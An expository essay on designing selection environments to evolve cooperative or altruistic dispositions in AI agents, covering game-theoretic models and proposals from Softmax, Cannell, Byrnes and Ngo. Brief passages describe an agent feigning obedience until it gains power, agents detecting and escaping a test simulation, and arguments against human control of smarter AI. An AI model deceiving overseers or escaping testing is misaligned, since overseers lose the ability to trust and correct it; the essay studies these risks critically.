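# Designing selection environments to instill cooperative or ethical dispositions in evolved agents

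## What it means to select for a disposition

Artificial evolution is a way of building computer agents without designing them in full. A program runs a population of agents, scores each one, copies the high scorers with small random changes, discards the rest, and repeats. Engineers have mostly used the method to produce agents that are good at a task, such as walking or playing a game. Some researchers propose using it to give agents a disposition, such as a tendency to cooperate or to care how others fare. They would set up the conditions of copying so that agents with the tendency leave more copies than agents without it, rather than write the tendency in directly.

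The selection environment consists of the tasks agents face, the partners they meet, whether the program scores individuals or groups, and what passes from one generation to the next. Fitness here means only the score that determines how many copies an agent, or a component of an agent, leaves. A disposition is whatever an agent carries from one situation to the next that makes it act one way rather than another. Much of the difficulty with the method arises because the program can't score dispositions directly, only what agents do or what results from it.

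### One agent and its two loops

The parts are easiest to see in a DeepMind agent described in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019). The agent plays Cleanup, a simple five-player video game on a grid. Apples grow in a field, and each is worth one point to whoever eats it. Waste collects in a river away from the field, and as it builds up, apples grow more slowly and eventually stop growing. Any player can clean the river, but cleaning earns no points. Each player does best by staying in the field while somebody else cleans, but if all five stay there, the apples run out.

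The agent has two neural networks, which are functions with adjustable numbers (weights). The policy network takes in the patch of grid around the agent and picks its next move. The reward network has only fourteen weights. It takes five numbers, one per player, each a tally of the points that player has earned lately, and turns them into a single number. The tallies fade by 2.5 percent a step, so an apple counts for half after about 27 steps. The network's output is called the intrinsic reward because the agent generates it for itself, in addition to the points from the game.

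Suppose an agent inherits a reward network whose output rises when other players eat. At first the agent moves more or less at random. It happens to clean a stretch of river and earns nothing for it, but apples later appear and its neighbors eat them. The reward network then outputs a positive number, and the learning algorithm, which reinforces actions that are followed by reward, makes cleaning more likely. The same accident would not reinforce cleaning in an agent whose reward network always outputs zero. Learning within one agent's life is called the inner loop, and it changes the policy network but not the reward network.

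The slower outer loop keeps a running average of the points each agent has earned in the game. It copies agents with high averages from a population of fifty, occasionally shifting a reward-network weight by 0.1 in the copy. It waits four million steps before evaluating a new agent, so that the agent's score reflects what it has learned with its inherited reward network. The average includes apples and the fines that players can impose on each other, but not intrinsic reward, so an agent can collect a great deal of intrinsic reward and never be copied.

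This arrangement belongs to a programme that Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, calls AI-generating algorithms. An outer loop produces the learner's architecture, learning rule and training environments, much as Darwinian evolution produced the human brain. Clune leaves open what the process that generates environments should aim for. Selecting for a disposition is one possible aim, and other agents are then the part of the environment that matters.

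### Why helping loses when partners are random

Cleanup is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. It is too complicated to analyze with simple arithmetic, so theorists use the donation game. Two agents meet, and each can help or not. An agent that helps loses 1, and its partner gains 3. If both help, each ends up with 2, and if neither does, each gets 0.

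These payoffs satisfy every inequality in the standard definition, as given in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023). Mutual help (2) beats both mutual refusal (0) and helping a defector (−1). Two helpers get 4 in total, more than the 2 that a helper and a defector get. An agent also has a reason to defect whatever its partner does. The reason is greed if the partner helps (3 against 2) and fear if it does not (0 against −1), though the definition requires only one of these.

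The table gives the average payoff per meeting in a population of 101 such agents, where each agent is equally likely to meet any other.

| Helpers among 101 agents | A helper earns | A defector earns | Gap | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 1.70 | 2.73 | 1.03 | 1.80 |
| 51 | 0.50 | 1.53 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 11 | −0.70 | 0.33 | 1.03 | 0.22 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 | 0.02 |

Defectors earn more than helpers by the same amount however many agents help. *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* derives this gap as $c + b/(N-1)$ for a population of $N$ agents, where $c$ is the cost of helping and $b$ is the benefit of being helped. The second term arises because a helper cannot be its own partner, and so meets slightly fewer helpers than a defector does. Making help more valuable therefore gives helpers no advantage over defectors.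 Raising the benefit from 3 to 30 increases everyone's payoff but widens the gap to 1.30.

The replicator equation, which *Investment preference promotes cooperation in spatial public goods game* uses for large populations, shows the effect of this over generations. The share of cooperators $f$ changes at a rate of $f(1-f)$ times the difference between the cooperators' payoff and the defectors', which here is −1. The share falls at a rate of 0.09 when nine agents in ten cooperate and 0.25 when half do, and it does not rise from any starting point. The defectors who take over earn less than the cooperators did at the start (0.33 in the third row of the table, against 1.70 in the first), but this does not slow their spread, because copying depends on who is earning more at the moment. Taylor and Nowak conclude more generally that cooperation needs some specific mechanism to evolve.

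The same thing happens one level down, to motives. Let each agent inherit a single weight $w$, and let its intrinsic reward be $w$ times whatever its partner gained from it. Helping is then worth $-1 + 3w$ to the learner, so the inner loop settles on helping whenever $w$ is above one third. Fitness includes only the −1. Agents with a large $w$ learn to help and therefore leave fewer copies, so the weights in the population decline until most are below one third, where the decline stops. An agent with $w = 0.3$ and one with $w = 0$ behave the same way and earn the same payoff in this game, so selection cannot distinguish mild concern from none.

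### The designer's four choices

If helpers met only helpers, they would earn 2 and the defectors 0. Most of the design work is making helpers meet each other more often than they would at random, or changing what the score measures. The designer sets four things.

1. Who meets whom. The alternative to random matching is assortment, the degree to which cooperators meet cooperators more often than chance would give. (How much of it helping needs is the subject of Hamilton's rule, which puts the threshold at cost over benefit, one third in this game.) Wang and colleagues produce assortment by brute force: in Cleanup they rank agents by how many steps each spent cleaning in its last game, then group agents of similar rank.
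2. Whose score counts. The program can copy agents according to their own points or according to their group's total. Selection that scores groups as well as individuals goes by the name of multi-level selection.
3. What agents inherit. A copy can take over the whole agent or one part of it. In one version of the DeepMind experiment the reward networks form a population of their own. All five players in a match use the same one, and it spreads according to their combined points, while each policy network spreads according to its own player's points. The copied policy comes with everything its parent learned, so skills pass on along with motives.
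4. What agents can observe of each other. A reward network that responds to other players' points needs to receive those points, and Wang and colleagues assume that it receives them perfectly. Outside a simulation the signal would be noisier, and other agents might fake it.

The choices interact. The Cleanup populations did no better than populations without reward networks when partners were random, scores were individual and each agent had a separate reward network. Grouping agents by rank, or giving them a shared network scored on the group's total, produced cooperation.

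Taylor and Nowak discuss five mechanisms by which cooperation can evolve, each of which amounts to one or more of these settings. Kin selection and network reciprocity (cooperators clustering among fixed neighbors) change which agents meet, and kin selection works because the agents that meet have inherited the same traits. Group selection changes whose score counts. Direct reciprocity (helping on condition that the partner returns the help) and indirect reciprocity (helping on condition that the return comes through reputation) require agents to remember a partner or know its record. Later work has added to these five. *Strategies for updating rules driven by reinforcement learning to solve social dilemmas* mentions punishment and feedback from the environment, among others.

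### Writing the preference in by hand

An alternative to evolution is to put concern for others directly into the reward. Du and colleagues describe a common method, in which an agent's reward is a mixture of its own points and the group's average, with weight $\beta$ on the group. In the donation game, an agent that helps loses 1 point and its partner gains 3, so the pair's average rises by 1. The agent therefore helps once $\beta$ exceeds one half. This method needs no generations or matching rule, but the agent helps a defector as readily as anyone else.

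Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, wrote in a subtler preference, one that economists had proposed to explain how people behave in laboratory games. The agent loses reward in proportion to how far others are ahead of it (weight $\alpha$, a crude model of envy) and in proportion to how far it is ahead of others (weight $\beta$, guilt). For two players with payoffs $r_1$ and $r_2$, the first player's reward is

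$$r_1 - \alpha\max(r_2 - r_1, 0) - \beta\max(r_1 - r_2, 0).$$

In the donation game, an agent that exploits a helper gets 3 and leaves its partner with −1, a lead of 4, so exploitation is worth $3 - 4\beta$ and helping back is worth 2. The agent therefore prefers to help when its guilt weight $\beta$ is above one quarter. With a defector, helping is worth $-1 - 4\alpha$ and refusing is worth 0, so the agent refuses. If it can tell cooperators from defectors, it cooperates only with cooperators, even without an explicit rule for reciprocity.

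In the video games, which preference helped depended on the dilemma. In Cleanup, guilt promoted cooperation but envy did not. In Harvest, where apples stop growing back if players pick an area bare, one envious agent among five could restrain the others by fining them, though the fines used up a large part of what the group gained. Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, and cooperation required most or all of the group to be guilty agents. So a designer who writes in a preference has to know in advance which dilemma the agents will face. One reason Wang and colleagues give for evolving the weights is that nobody can anticipate the best ones for every environment. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether evolution would produce inequity aversion.

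The two approaches are less distinct than they look, however. Hughes and colleagues tried many values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and kept the ones that gave the strongest results, which is a small outer loop run by hand. The designer also chooses the fitness criterion. Someone who copies reward networks according to the combined points of five players has decided that combined points are what matters, as has someone who sets every agent's reward to the group's total.

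Writing a preference by hand and selecting for one differ in where the designer specifies the value. In the hand-written case, the value is in the signal the agent learns from. Under selection, it is in the rule for copying. The agent need not receive the score used for copying, and learns instead from whatever intrinsic reward did well under the rule. This changes what the designer knows. A designer who writes the preference can read it in the formula but has to guess how a group with that preference will fare, while one who selects can see how the groups fared but has to work out what sort of preference was responsible.

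### Three things called altruism

When selection produces agents that help each other, researchers may report that altruism has evolved, but "altruism" can mean at least three different results.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* (2003) defines an organism as altruistic if its behavior benefits others but lowers its own reproductive fitness, meaning its expected number of offspring. By this definition, an animal that has fewer offspring because it helped another animal have more is altruistic whatever its motive. The definition is harder to apply in artificial evolution, because the designer decides what fitness is. An agent that leaves the apples to clean the river gives up points. If the program copies by individual points, cleaning lowers the agent's fitness. But the network that sent the agent to the river may gain copies from the same act if the program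 copies reward networks by the group's total.

Philosophers usually define altruism by its motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* counts an act as altruistic when the agent wants to benefit someone for that person's sake. Sacrifice is not necessary. A man too ill to use his theater ticket, who phones the box office so that somebody else can have the seat, may act from pure altruism and lose nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* frames the question as whether any of our ultimate desires are for the good of others. Here, terminal concern means valuing another's welfare for its own sake and not as a means to one's own ends. According to Du and colleagues, machine-learning researchers also use "altruistic" to mean caring about others' wellbeing, not necessarily at one's own expense. But a term in a reward formula only determines what training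 reinforces, and doesn't establish that the trained agent has anything like an ultimate desire.

The last of the three is conditional cooperation, which stops without returned help, reputation or punishment. The biologist Robert Trivers wrote about it in 1971 as reciprocal altruism. Its best-known form is tit-for-tat. *Game theory in biology* describes this strategy as cooperating first and then doing whatever the partner did in the previous round. Helping a tit-for-tat player is a good investment. Over ten rounds of the donation game, two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each, while a player that always defects against tit-for-tat earns only 3, all of it in the first round.

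Any of these can occur without the others. The earlier agent with weight $w = 0.2$ values its partner's gain for its own sake, but it never helps in the donation game because the 0.6 of intrinsic reward it would get is less than the 1 point it would give up. An agent with $w = 0.5$ always helps. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, it behaves the same for the first nine as an agent that cares only about its own points and knows the tenth round is the last. In the tenth round, the selfish agent keeps its point instead of helping, and it finishes with 21 points to the other's 20.

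## The proposals and what they claim

Researchers who propose selection as a route to safe AI want more than agents that clean a river in a video game. They want a disposition that lasts when the agents become very capable and start dealing with people. The most organized attempt is at Softmax, a research lab co-founded by Emmett Shear, who earlier co-founded the streaming site Twitch. Softmax's *Align to flourish*, from April 2025, is its mission statement. Three researchers had published proposals of their own between 2020 and 2022: Richard Ngo in *Safety via selection for obedience*, Steven Byrnes in the essay series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, and Jake Cannell in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the range of abilities a human has.)

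| Proposal | Training environment | What the process keeps | Disposition expected | Route to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Simple multiplayer worlds | Behavior that earns reward in a group | A shared goal of the group's flourishing | Groups combine into larger agents, which eventually include people |
| Cannell | Sealed simulations | Agent designs that pass tests of altruism | Concern for what others value, or for their power to pursue it | Engineers deploy a design that passed |
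| Byrnes | An upbringing among others | Drives copied from the human brain | Human-like feelings such as compassion | The drives respond to people as they do in humans |
| Ngo | Tasks that agents must divide among themselves | Agents that follow other agents' instructions | Obedience | People give the instructions |

### A group whose members share a goal

Softmax uses the term "organic alignment" for what happens when individuals who depend on each other take on a further goal, the healthy development of the group. Its main example is the body. Liver and muscle cells do different work, but both serve the organism, which Softmax regards as a new individual whose goals are not a simple sum of the cells' goals.

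Softmax plans to train agents in stages, starting with reinforcement learning in game-like worlds until they can align in small groups. Each successful group then functions as one larger agent, and interactions among these larger agents are used to train more capable ones. The lab intends to repeat the cycle until the agents can align with humans in the same way. Each agent has to find its role while all the others are still finding theirs, so the problem keeps changing. This sequence of challenges, which agents create for each other as they adapt, is called a social autocurriculum. Softmax concludes that the learning process has to be about as powerful as evolution or culture.

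Cells in a body, however, have an unusual reason to cooperate. They descend from one fertilized egg and carry nearly the same genes, and a muscle cell can pass those genes to the next generation only by helping the body's egg or sperm cells do so. The mission statement names no equivalent for artificial agents. It describes agents that learn in groups but doesn't specify whose score counts or what agents inherit. In Wang and colleagues' work, settings like these determined whether agents cleaned the river.

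The case for organic alignment rests largely on an argument against control. According to Softmax, most AI labs try to align a system by making it obey a person or a set of rules. This fails when the person or the rules are wrong, which becomes more likely as the system gets smarter. Control is therefore most reliable when the AI is weak and control is least needed. For example, suppose a supervisor gets one decision in twenty wrong. An assistant that would get half of them wrong on its own does better by obeying, but one that would get one in a hundred wrong does worse.

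The arithmetic only works if the assistant and the supervisor want the same result. If the assistant is more skilled but wants something else, its disagreement is no sign that the supervisor is mistaken, and its obedience protects the supervisor. Softmax holds that a smarter agent is also better at aligning itself, but it would presumably be better at seeming aligned too. The argument is a good reason not to rely on control forever, but it doesn't show that agents trained together in games would come to want what humans want.

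### Kinship as a share of reward

The most concrete part of the work is a grid world with open-source code. According to the documentation for *Metta AI*, agents can see only a few squares around them. They collect diamonds, turn them into energy at charging stations and exchange the energy for reward at an altar. Every action uses energy. An agent can attack another, which freezes the victim for a while and lets the attacker take its resources. Shields absorb attacks but drain energy. Agents can also give each other energy and leave markers to communicate.

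The designers add kinship by having agents share reward. Each pair of agents has a kinship score, which the designers can draw at random from a distribution or set by sorting agents into teams, clans or families. In the simplest version, an agent would receive a fraction $k$ of whatever its partner earns. In the donation game, it would learn to help partners with $k$ above one third and refuse the others.

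The threshold is the same as for the inherited weight $w$, but selection reduced $w$, whereas $k$ stays where the designer sets it. Metta's reward sharing is therefore closer to a preference written in by hand than to one produced by selection, despite its evolutionary inspiration. A planned addition, mate selection, would let the agents make some of the choice themselves, since they could give something up to share future rewards with a partner. The developers suggest that this could start an arms race in signaling that makes the agents more intelligent.

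David Bloomin's talk *Metta Learning* presents reward sharing as a way to get both general intelligence and cooperation. Purely competitive games tend to settle into strategies that no player gains by leaving, and learning then stalls. When agents' relationships range from close kin to strangers, they have to keep learning about each other's minds, and Bloomin hopes this lets them handle situations they never met in training.

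According to the documentation, the agents should learn to coordinate with close kin, negotiate with distant kin and compete with strangers. An agent trained this way has learned to treat strangers as rivals. Someone would have to decide what kinship score a human gets, and once the agent leaves the grid, it no longer receives a share of anyone else's reward.

### Cooperation that survives incentives

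Softmax's more recent thinking starts from an online poll. Everyone presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live. For example, if 49 out of 100 people press blue, those 49 die, but two more blue presses would save everyone. Anyone who presses red always survives, so nobody dies if all 100 press red.

Agarwal (2026) reports in *Red Button, Blue Button* that language models that replied quickly often chose blue. Models that reasoned at length, or whose training had concentrated on formal problems, more often chose red because it can't hurt the chooser. Agarwal cautions that small changes in wording alter the answers, so the pattern is suggestive at most. He interprets the quick answer as a social habit absorbed from human text. He attributes the slow one to training on math and code, which leads a system to look for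 the best move while holding everyone else's choices fixed. Neither habit provides the most important information for the decision, which is how the others in the population will choose.

His remedy is "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution". Models would train in environments with real bargaining, reputation, public goods and repair of broken trust. They would earn reward for reasoning well about other reasoners and for finding forms of cooperation that hold up when agents could gain by cheating. Agarwal argues by analogy with programming that reading about cooperation may not be enough. Models learned to code by reading code, but became far more dependable when training ran their programs and checked the results.

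However, a program either passes its tests or fails them, and Agarwal doesn't specify an equivalent test for social reasoning. If the designer uses the agents' earnings instead, training will reinforce whatever increases earnings, which may or may not be cooperation.

He does say that the norms such agents follow should be predictable to other agents, learnable by weaker ones, and workable without everyone being a saint. Reputation, audits and institutions would enforce these norms. All of this is conditional cooperation. Softmax elsewhere calls basic cooperation through trade the "seed of care", which can develop into full alignment. The lab thus expects cooperation that benefits the agent to come first and concern for others to develop from it. That second step needs an explanation, because in the donation game an agent with mild concern leaves no more copies than an agent with none.

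Agarwal acknowledges that the process that produced bodies, packs and societies also produced cancers, evolutionary arms races, slavery and factory farming. He concedes that an arms race among artificial agents might make them quicker to learn to defect and hide their motives, and that the group might become harder to steer. A collective could also hold together well and still treat humans as parasites on it. He replies that a world of many interacting agents may be coming regardless of what anyone prefers, and that even a single dominant AI would have to deal with people, governments and the further agents it creates. He also objects to fixing values in advance. A century ago many people thought it obvious that good parents beat their children, and an AI loyal to the preferences of 2026 would lock in similar mistakes.

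In October 2026 Bloomin and Shear added two essays, which Softmax's *Writing* lists with short descriptions. *Origins of Trust* starts from the claim that every alignment plan ends with AI systems people trust, and contrasts two theories of where that trust comes from. *The Field of AI Alignment* surveys the main approaches, what each assumes, and where each is weakest.

Softmax has so far released mostly argument and code. Its list of writing includes no experimental papers, although it may have published results elsewhere. The Metta documentation explains how to train and evaluate agents but doesn't report whether kinship made them cooperate, and Agarwal's essay describes no training run. Softmax's *Media* lists a July 2025 talk as a technical overview of how the lab uses multi-agent learning to evolve cooperation.

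The lab's home page now promotes leagues of multiplayer games instead, in which people enter coding agents, watch them play, improve them and climb the rankings. Softmax claims there that the skills an agent earns, such as cooperation and negotiation, carry over into the real world. A league is a kind of selection environment, since players keep the prompts and programs that win, but it favors cooperative agents only if cooperation wins the game.

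### Testing for care in a sealed world

Cannell relies more on the test than on the society. He thinks the brain already has mechanisms that align people with each other, namely empathy, altruism and love, and that engineers can build improved versions into AI based on deep learning. LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", where empowerment is roughly how many different futures someone can bring about. When an agent can't tell what another person wants, it can fall back on empowering them, which can still leave them better able to get it. *Blog post review* (2022), an outside assessment, describes these ideas as potentially important for alignment but suggests that many readers gave up before reaching them.

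Cannell proposes turning alignment into a benchmark by building simulated worlds that capture the essentials of the real problem. Engineers would try a design in these worlds, measure how its agents behave, and revise it. Image recognition progressed in a similar way once researchers had a large standard set of pictures to compete on. Cannell accepts that the benchmark doesn't solve the problem alone, since somebody still has to come up with a design that passes.

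The test is credible because the agents grow up in a world without information about humans, machine learning or simulations, so they have no reason to suspect that anyone is watching. The decisive observation comes after an agent has gained power over its world and no longer needs anybody's goodwill. Conditional cooperation should stop at that point, while terminal concern for others should persist. None of the other proposals includes a direct test of this difference.

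It is hard to make the simulated world realistic enough that good behavior in it is evidence of good behavior outside, without giving the agents enough information to discover that they are in a simulation and escape. Cannell thinks realism matters less than it seems to, because intelligence and alignment would be much the same in a universe with quite different physics. If he is wrong, an agent could be kind to villagers in the simulation but not know how to treat people whose lives are nothing like the villagers' lives.

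### Instincts and obedience

Byrnes proposes copying what evolution has already produced in humans rather than running a new search. His plan for "social-instinct AGI" is to find out how the human brain produces drives such as compassion, build equivalents into an AI's reward system, and give the AI a suitable upbringing. Designers could leave out drives they don't want, such as envy. The argument for this approach is that these drives, together with a human childhood, have produced many people who care about others for their own sake, and no other method has a comparable record. The same combination has also produced plenty of cruel people, and neuroscientists don't yet know how the relevant circuits work.

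Byrnes also considers an outer loop that would search for social drives without anyone understanding them. This would avoid the neuroscience work but give up much of the advantage. The search would favor whichever drives succeeded among those agents in that simulation, and these might be as different from ours as a chimpanzee's or an ant's. The agents would get along with each other, but the designer would have no formula that explains why.

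Ngo argues that if AGI is trained through agents interacting in open-ended worlds, the agents will learn much of what they know from each other rather than from the reward function, and overseers will often have no clear standard for grading an action. Changing the structure of the world may then shape the agents' behavior more than grading does. Humans, for instance, became altruistic partly because they could recognize kin, read intentions and gossip, which helped cooperators find each other.

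Ngo would select for obedience by giving agents different specialties and tasks that go well only if some agents follow others' instructions. Obedience is a less demanding target for selection than general benevolence, and it leaves an obvious role for humans, who would later give the instructions. But Softmax argues that this arrangement will fail as AI gets stronger, so the two proposals can't both be right about what to select for.

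A related essay, *Multi-agent safety*, explains why the motives have to be right from the start. Suppose an agent learns early to value amassing resources because that was useful in most of its training, and engineers then train it a little more to be a good chief executive who doesn't hoard. It may give up the old goal, or it may work out that the best way to amass resources is to feign obedience until it has more power. In both cases it looks like a good chief executive. The same worry applies to selection for obedience, since an agent can follow instructions throughout training because obedience is rewarded.

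Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, made a broader case for artificial societies in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2023). They argue that AI is getting good at absorbing data and that the bottleneck is moving to producing new data. Social life has always produced new data for living things, through arms races, learning from others and accumulated culture. The paper is about intelligence rather than kindness, and the useful pressures it lists include "Machiavellian selection", in which individuals gain by outwitting each other. It is relevant here because if societies of agents are a good way to build capable AI, companies will build them anyway, and somebody will have to choose the rules.

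### What a search may find instead

Nick Bostrom considered this approach before any of these proposals. Chapter 12 of *Superintelligence* (2014) reviews evolutionary selection as one method of value loading, the problem of getting an artificial agent to pursue human values. Bostrom thinks the method is unpromising, though evolution has produced creatures with human values at least once, which is some reason to try it. His concern is that a powerful search process such as evolution may find something that satisfies the criterion as written but not what its designer intended.

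A designer who wants generous agents might copy the agents whose neighbors end up with the most apples. This rule would favor generous agents, but also agents that simply move in next to rich neighbors. The designer can amend the rule each time a new trick appears. A rule that covered everything people care about would be safe, but writing it is the value-loading problem again. Bostrom adds that evaluating candidates requires running them, including the bad ones, which is dangerous if they are powerful.

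Proponents can answer parts of this. Cannell's sealed world is meant to address the danger of running bad candidates, and his test of agents that have gained power is harder to game than a count of apples. Softmax can reply that Bostrom assumes a fixed criterion, whereas the standard in its worlds keeps changing as other agents adapt. That helps only somewhat, because a training run still reinforces something specific, chosen by whoever wrote the reward. Ngo would reply that agents that learn together will put selection pressure on each other anyway, so the alternative to designed pressure may be accidental pressure.

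Bostrom's other objection is moral. Natural selection works through enormous suffering and early death, and he remarks that nature's experiments would never pass an ethics review. Evolving minds like ours on a computer could reproduce that suffering if the minds can feel. He calls this mind crime. The concern hardly applies to the Cleanup agents, but it grows as agents become more sophisticated, and the proposals meant to produce real concern for others need sophisticated agents. This is awkward for Softmax, whose mission statement refers to alignment among "all people, both human and digital". If some of its future agents are people, discarding the low scorers is a serious matter.

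### The price of a generation

The remaining objection is that selection requires too much computation. In an earlier chapter, Bostrom estimates what it would take to repeat the evolution of nervous systems by simulating a billion years of animal brains in one year. His estimate is between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second, depending mainly on how much detail a simulated neuron needs. The fastest supercomputers today perform about $10^{18}$, so even the low estimate is about ten trillion times their speed.

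Nobody proposes to start with worms, and Bostrom grants that a designer could be far more efficient than nature. But the outer loop still multiplies the computation needed for one lifetime by the size of the population and the number of generations. Wang and colleagues evaluated fifty agents after four million steps each, so they needed 200 million steps of play to score one round of reward networks with fourteen weights apiece.

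Cannell expects an AGI to need about twenty years of experience, which he thinks engineers could compress about a hundredfold by running many copies in parallel. Training one agent would then take about ten weeks. A population of fifty evolving over a hundred generations would need 100,000 years of experience, and even with all fifty agents training at the same time, the process would take twenty years. That is too slow for a blind search, so Cannell's version relies on engineers to choose each new design with some care, which reduces the number of trials needed.

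His sealed worlds have another drawback compared with ordinary training. The agents can't learn from the internet, because they would find out about humans, machine learning and simulations, so the world has to supply their education as well as their tests. Engineers could build one such world and reuse it for many designs. Starting from an existing language model would take far fewer resources, because it can already talk and plan, but it would also start with knowledge of simulations and their use in testing AI.

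## When selection favors helping, and when it favors a preference for it

All of these proposals need an arrangement that lets helpful agents leave more copies than unhelpful ones. Biologists and economists have worked out how strong that arrangement has to be in simple games. In most of this work, an agent inherits a rule for behavior, such as "help", and follows it. In a smaller literature, agents inherit a preference and work out for themselves what to do, which is closer to what the designers want.

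### Hamilton's rule

In the donation game, an agent can pay a cost $c$ to give its partner a benefit $b$. Suppose that with probability $r$ the partner is a copy of the agent, and otherwise it is a random member of a large population in which a share $f$ help. A helper then meets another helper with probability $r + (1-r)f$, while a defector meets one with probability $(1-r)f$. Their average payoffs are

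$$\text{helper: } b\,[r + (1-r)f] - c \qquad \text{defector: } b\,(1-r)f.$$

The difference is $rb - c$, so helping spreads when $rb > c$. This is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964 with $r$ as the genetic relatedness of the two animals. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the threshold is $r = 1/3$. The share $f$ cancels, so the rule is the same for the first few helpers among defectors as for a large majority.

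The rule also applies to the earlier table, where defectors earned 1.03 more than helpers. None of the 101 agents can be its own partner, so $r$ there is −1/100 and $rb - c$ is −1.03.

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, calculate $r$ for siblings. Each child copies a trait from one of its two parents at random. If a child has a rare trait, almost certainly only one parent had it, so a full sibling has it with probability one half and a half-sibling with probability one quarter. In the donation game with our numbers, selection therefore favors helping a full sibling but not a half-sibling.

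Assortment can arise without genes. Alger and Weibull imagine business schools with a hundred students per class, in which a teacher changes the ethics of forty students in one class. Half of all graduates go into business with a classmate. A student with the new ethics has about a 20 percent chance of a partner who shares them (one half times 39/99). In our game, helping can't spread at so low a chance. About 85 percent of graduates would have to go into business with a classmate.

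A designer of artificial agents can go much further than a business school by filling every match with copies of one agent, which makes $r$ equal to 1. Selection then favors any help that adds more to the recipient's fitness than it takes from the helper's. Researchers have also tested Hamilton's rule in evolving robots.

### Other conditions for helping

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) presents Hamilton's rule and four other conditions, all of them thresholds on the ratio of benefit to cost.

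| Mechanism | Helping can succeed when | With $b = 3$, $c = 1$ | What the designer arranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | $r > c/b$ | Relatedness above 1/3 | Agents meet others that inherited the same traits |
| Direct reciprocity | $w > c/b$ | Chance of another round above 1/3 | Partners meet again and remember each other |
| Indirect reciprocity | $q > c/b$ | Chance of knowing a partner's record above 1/3 | Agents can see reputations |
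| Network reciprocity | $b/c > k$ | Fewer than 3 neighbors each | Partners are fixed, and copies go to neighboring places |
| Group selection | $b/c > 1 + n/m$ | Maximum group size less than twice the number of groups | Whole groups replace each other |

Suppose direct reciprocity takes the form of tit-for-tat, and each round leads to another with probability $w$. Two tit-for-tat players expect to earn $(b-c)/(1-w)$ each, while a player that always defects against tit-for-tat earns only $b$, in the first round. Tit-for-tat therefore does better against itself than a defector does against it when $w > c/b$. This only shows that defectors can't take over once tit-for-tat is common. A single tit-for-tat player among defectors loses $c$ in the first round of every match.

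In a simple model of indirect reciprocity, agents help everyone except those they know to be defectors, and they know a partner's record with probability $q$. Among such agents, a helper gets $b - c$ on average, while a defector gets $(1-q)b$ because only partners who don't know its record help it. Helpers therefore do better when $q > c/b$.

On a network, each agent has $k$ fixed neighbors. Helpers benefit from ending up next to their own copies, but they may also compete with those copies for space. Nowak's condition applies when an agent dies and its neighbors compete to fill the gap. The advantage disappears if the whole population competes to reproduce and each copy replaces one of its parent's neighbors. So a designer who puts agents on a grid to encourage cooperation also has to choose the right copying rule.

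In the model of group selection, agents leave copies within their own group according to their payoffs. When a group reaches size $n$, it may split in two, and another group then dies out, which keeps the number of groups at $m$. With fifty agents in ten groups of five, selection favors helping only if the benefit to the recipient is more than 1.5 times the helper's loss. With the same fifty in two groups of 25, the benefit must be more than 13.5 times the loss, because defectors have longer to spread within a group and there are few other groups to compete with it. The network and group conditions are approximations for when payoffs have only a small effect on who reproduces, and the group condition also assumes that groups rarely split.

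Some of the same thresholds apply when agents learn, without any selection. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of selfish reinforcement learners playing repeated donation games. The discount factor $\gamma$, which measures how much a learner values the next round compared with this one, takes the place of $w$. The learners can learn to cooperate until the partner defects and then never again, a strategy that is stable in the mathematical analysis when $\gamma > c/b$. A more forgiving strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, returns to cooperation after both players have defected. It requires $\gamma > c/(b-c)$, which is one half in our game, and was more reliable in simulations. Tit-for-tat is not stable. A tit-for-tat player's partner learns to always cooperate if it is patient and to always defect if it is impatient.

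The environment can also reward helping. In another of Geng and colleagues' games, mutual cooperation keeps the environment productive and any defection degrades it. If help is worth 3 in the productive state and 1 in the degraded one, patient learners ($\gamma$ above one half) can settle on cooperating in both states without knowing anything about each other's past. All of these learners are designed to be self-interested, so their cooperation isn't evidence that they care about anyone else.

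Some cooperation doesn't even serve the agent's own interests. In a one-shot donation game, learners that start with a high opinion of cooperation can keep cooperating because they try defection too rarely to learn that it has a higher payoff. With our payoffs, this can happen when they explore less than about 42 percent of the time, and the cooperation disappears when they explore more.

### Kin or group: a dispute about accounting

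Biologists disagree about whether group selection is a separate process or kin selection described another way. A population of pairs shows why the question arises. Let half the agents be helpers and $r$ be one half.

| Pair | Share of pairs | Helper earns | Defector earns | Pair average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two helpers | 3/8 | 2 | – | 2 |
| One of each | 1/4 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Two defectors | 3/8 | – | 0 | 0 |

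In kin accounting, we compare individuals. Helpers average 1.25 and defectors 0.75, and the difference of 0.5 equals $rb - c$. By the replicator equation, the share of helpers rises at a rate of 1/8.

Group accounting adds the effect of selection between pairs to the effect of selection within them. Pairs with more helpers earn more, which raises the share of helpers at a rate of 3/8. Within mixed pairs, the defector earns 4 points more than the helper, which lowers that share at a rate of 1/4. The net rate is again 1/8. The two methods agree for any $r$ in this game because both add up the same payoffs.

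Many biologists conclude that group selection adds nothing, because it favors helping only when the benefits go disproportionately to other helpers, and $r$ already measures that. Others reply that a general method of calculation doesn't identify a cause, because one can calculate a "relatedness" for groups that compete and split even if they formed without family ties. The dispute became heated in 2010, when Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson attacked the standard theory of kin selection in *Nature*. More than a hundred biologists signed a reply.

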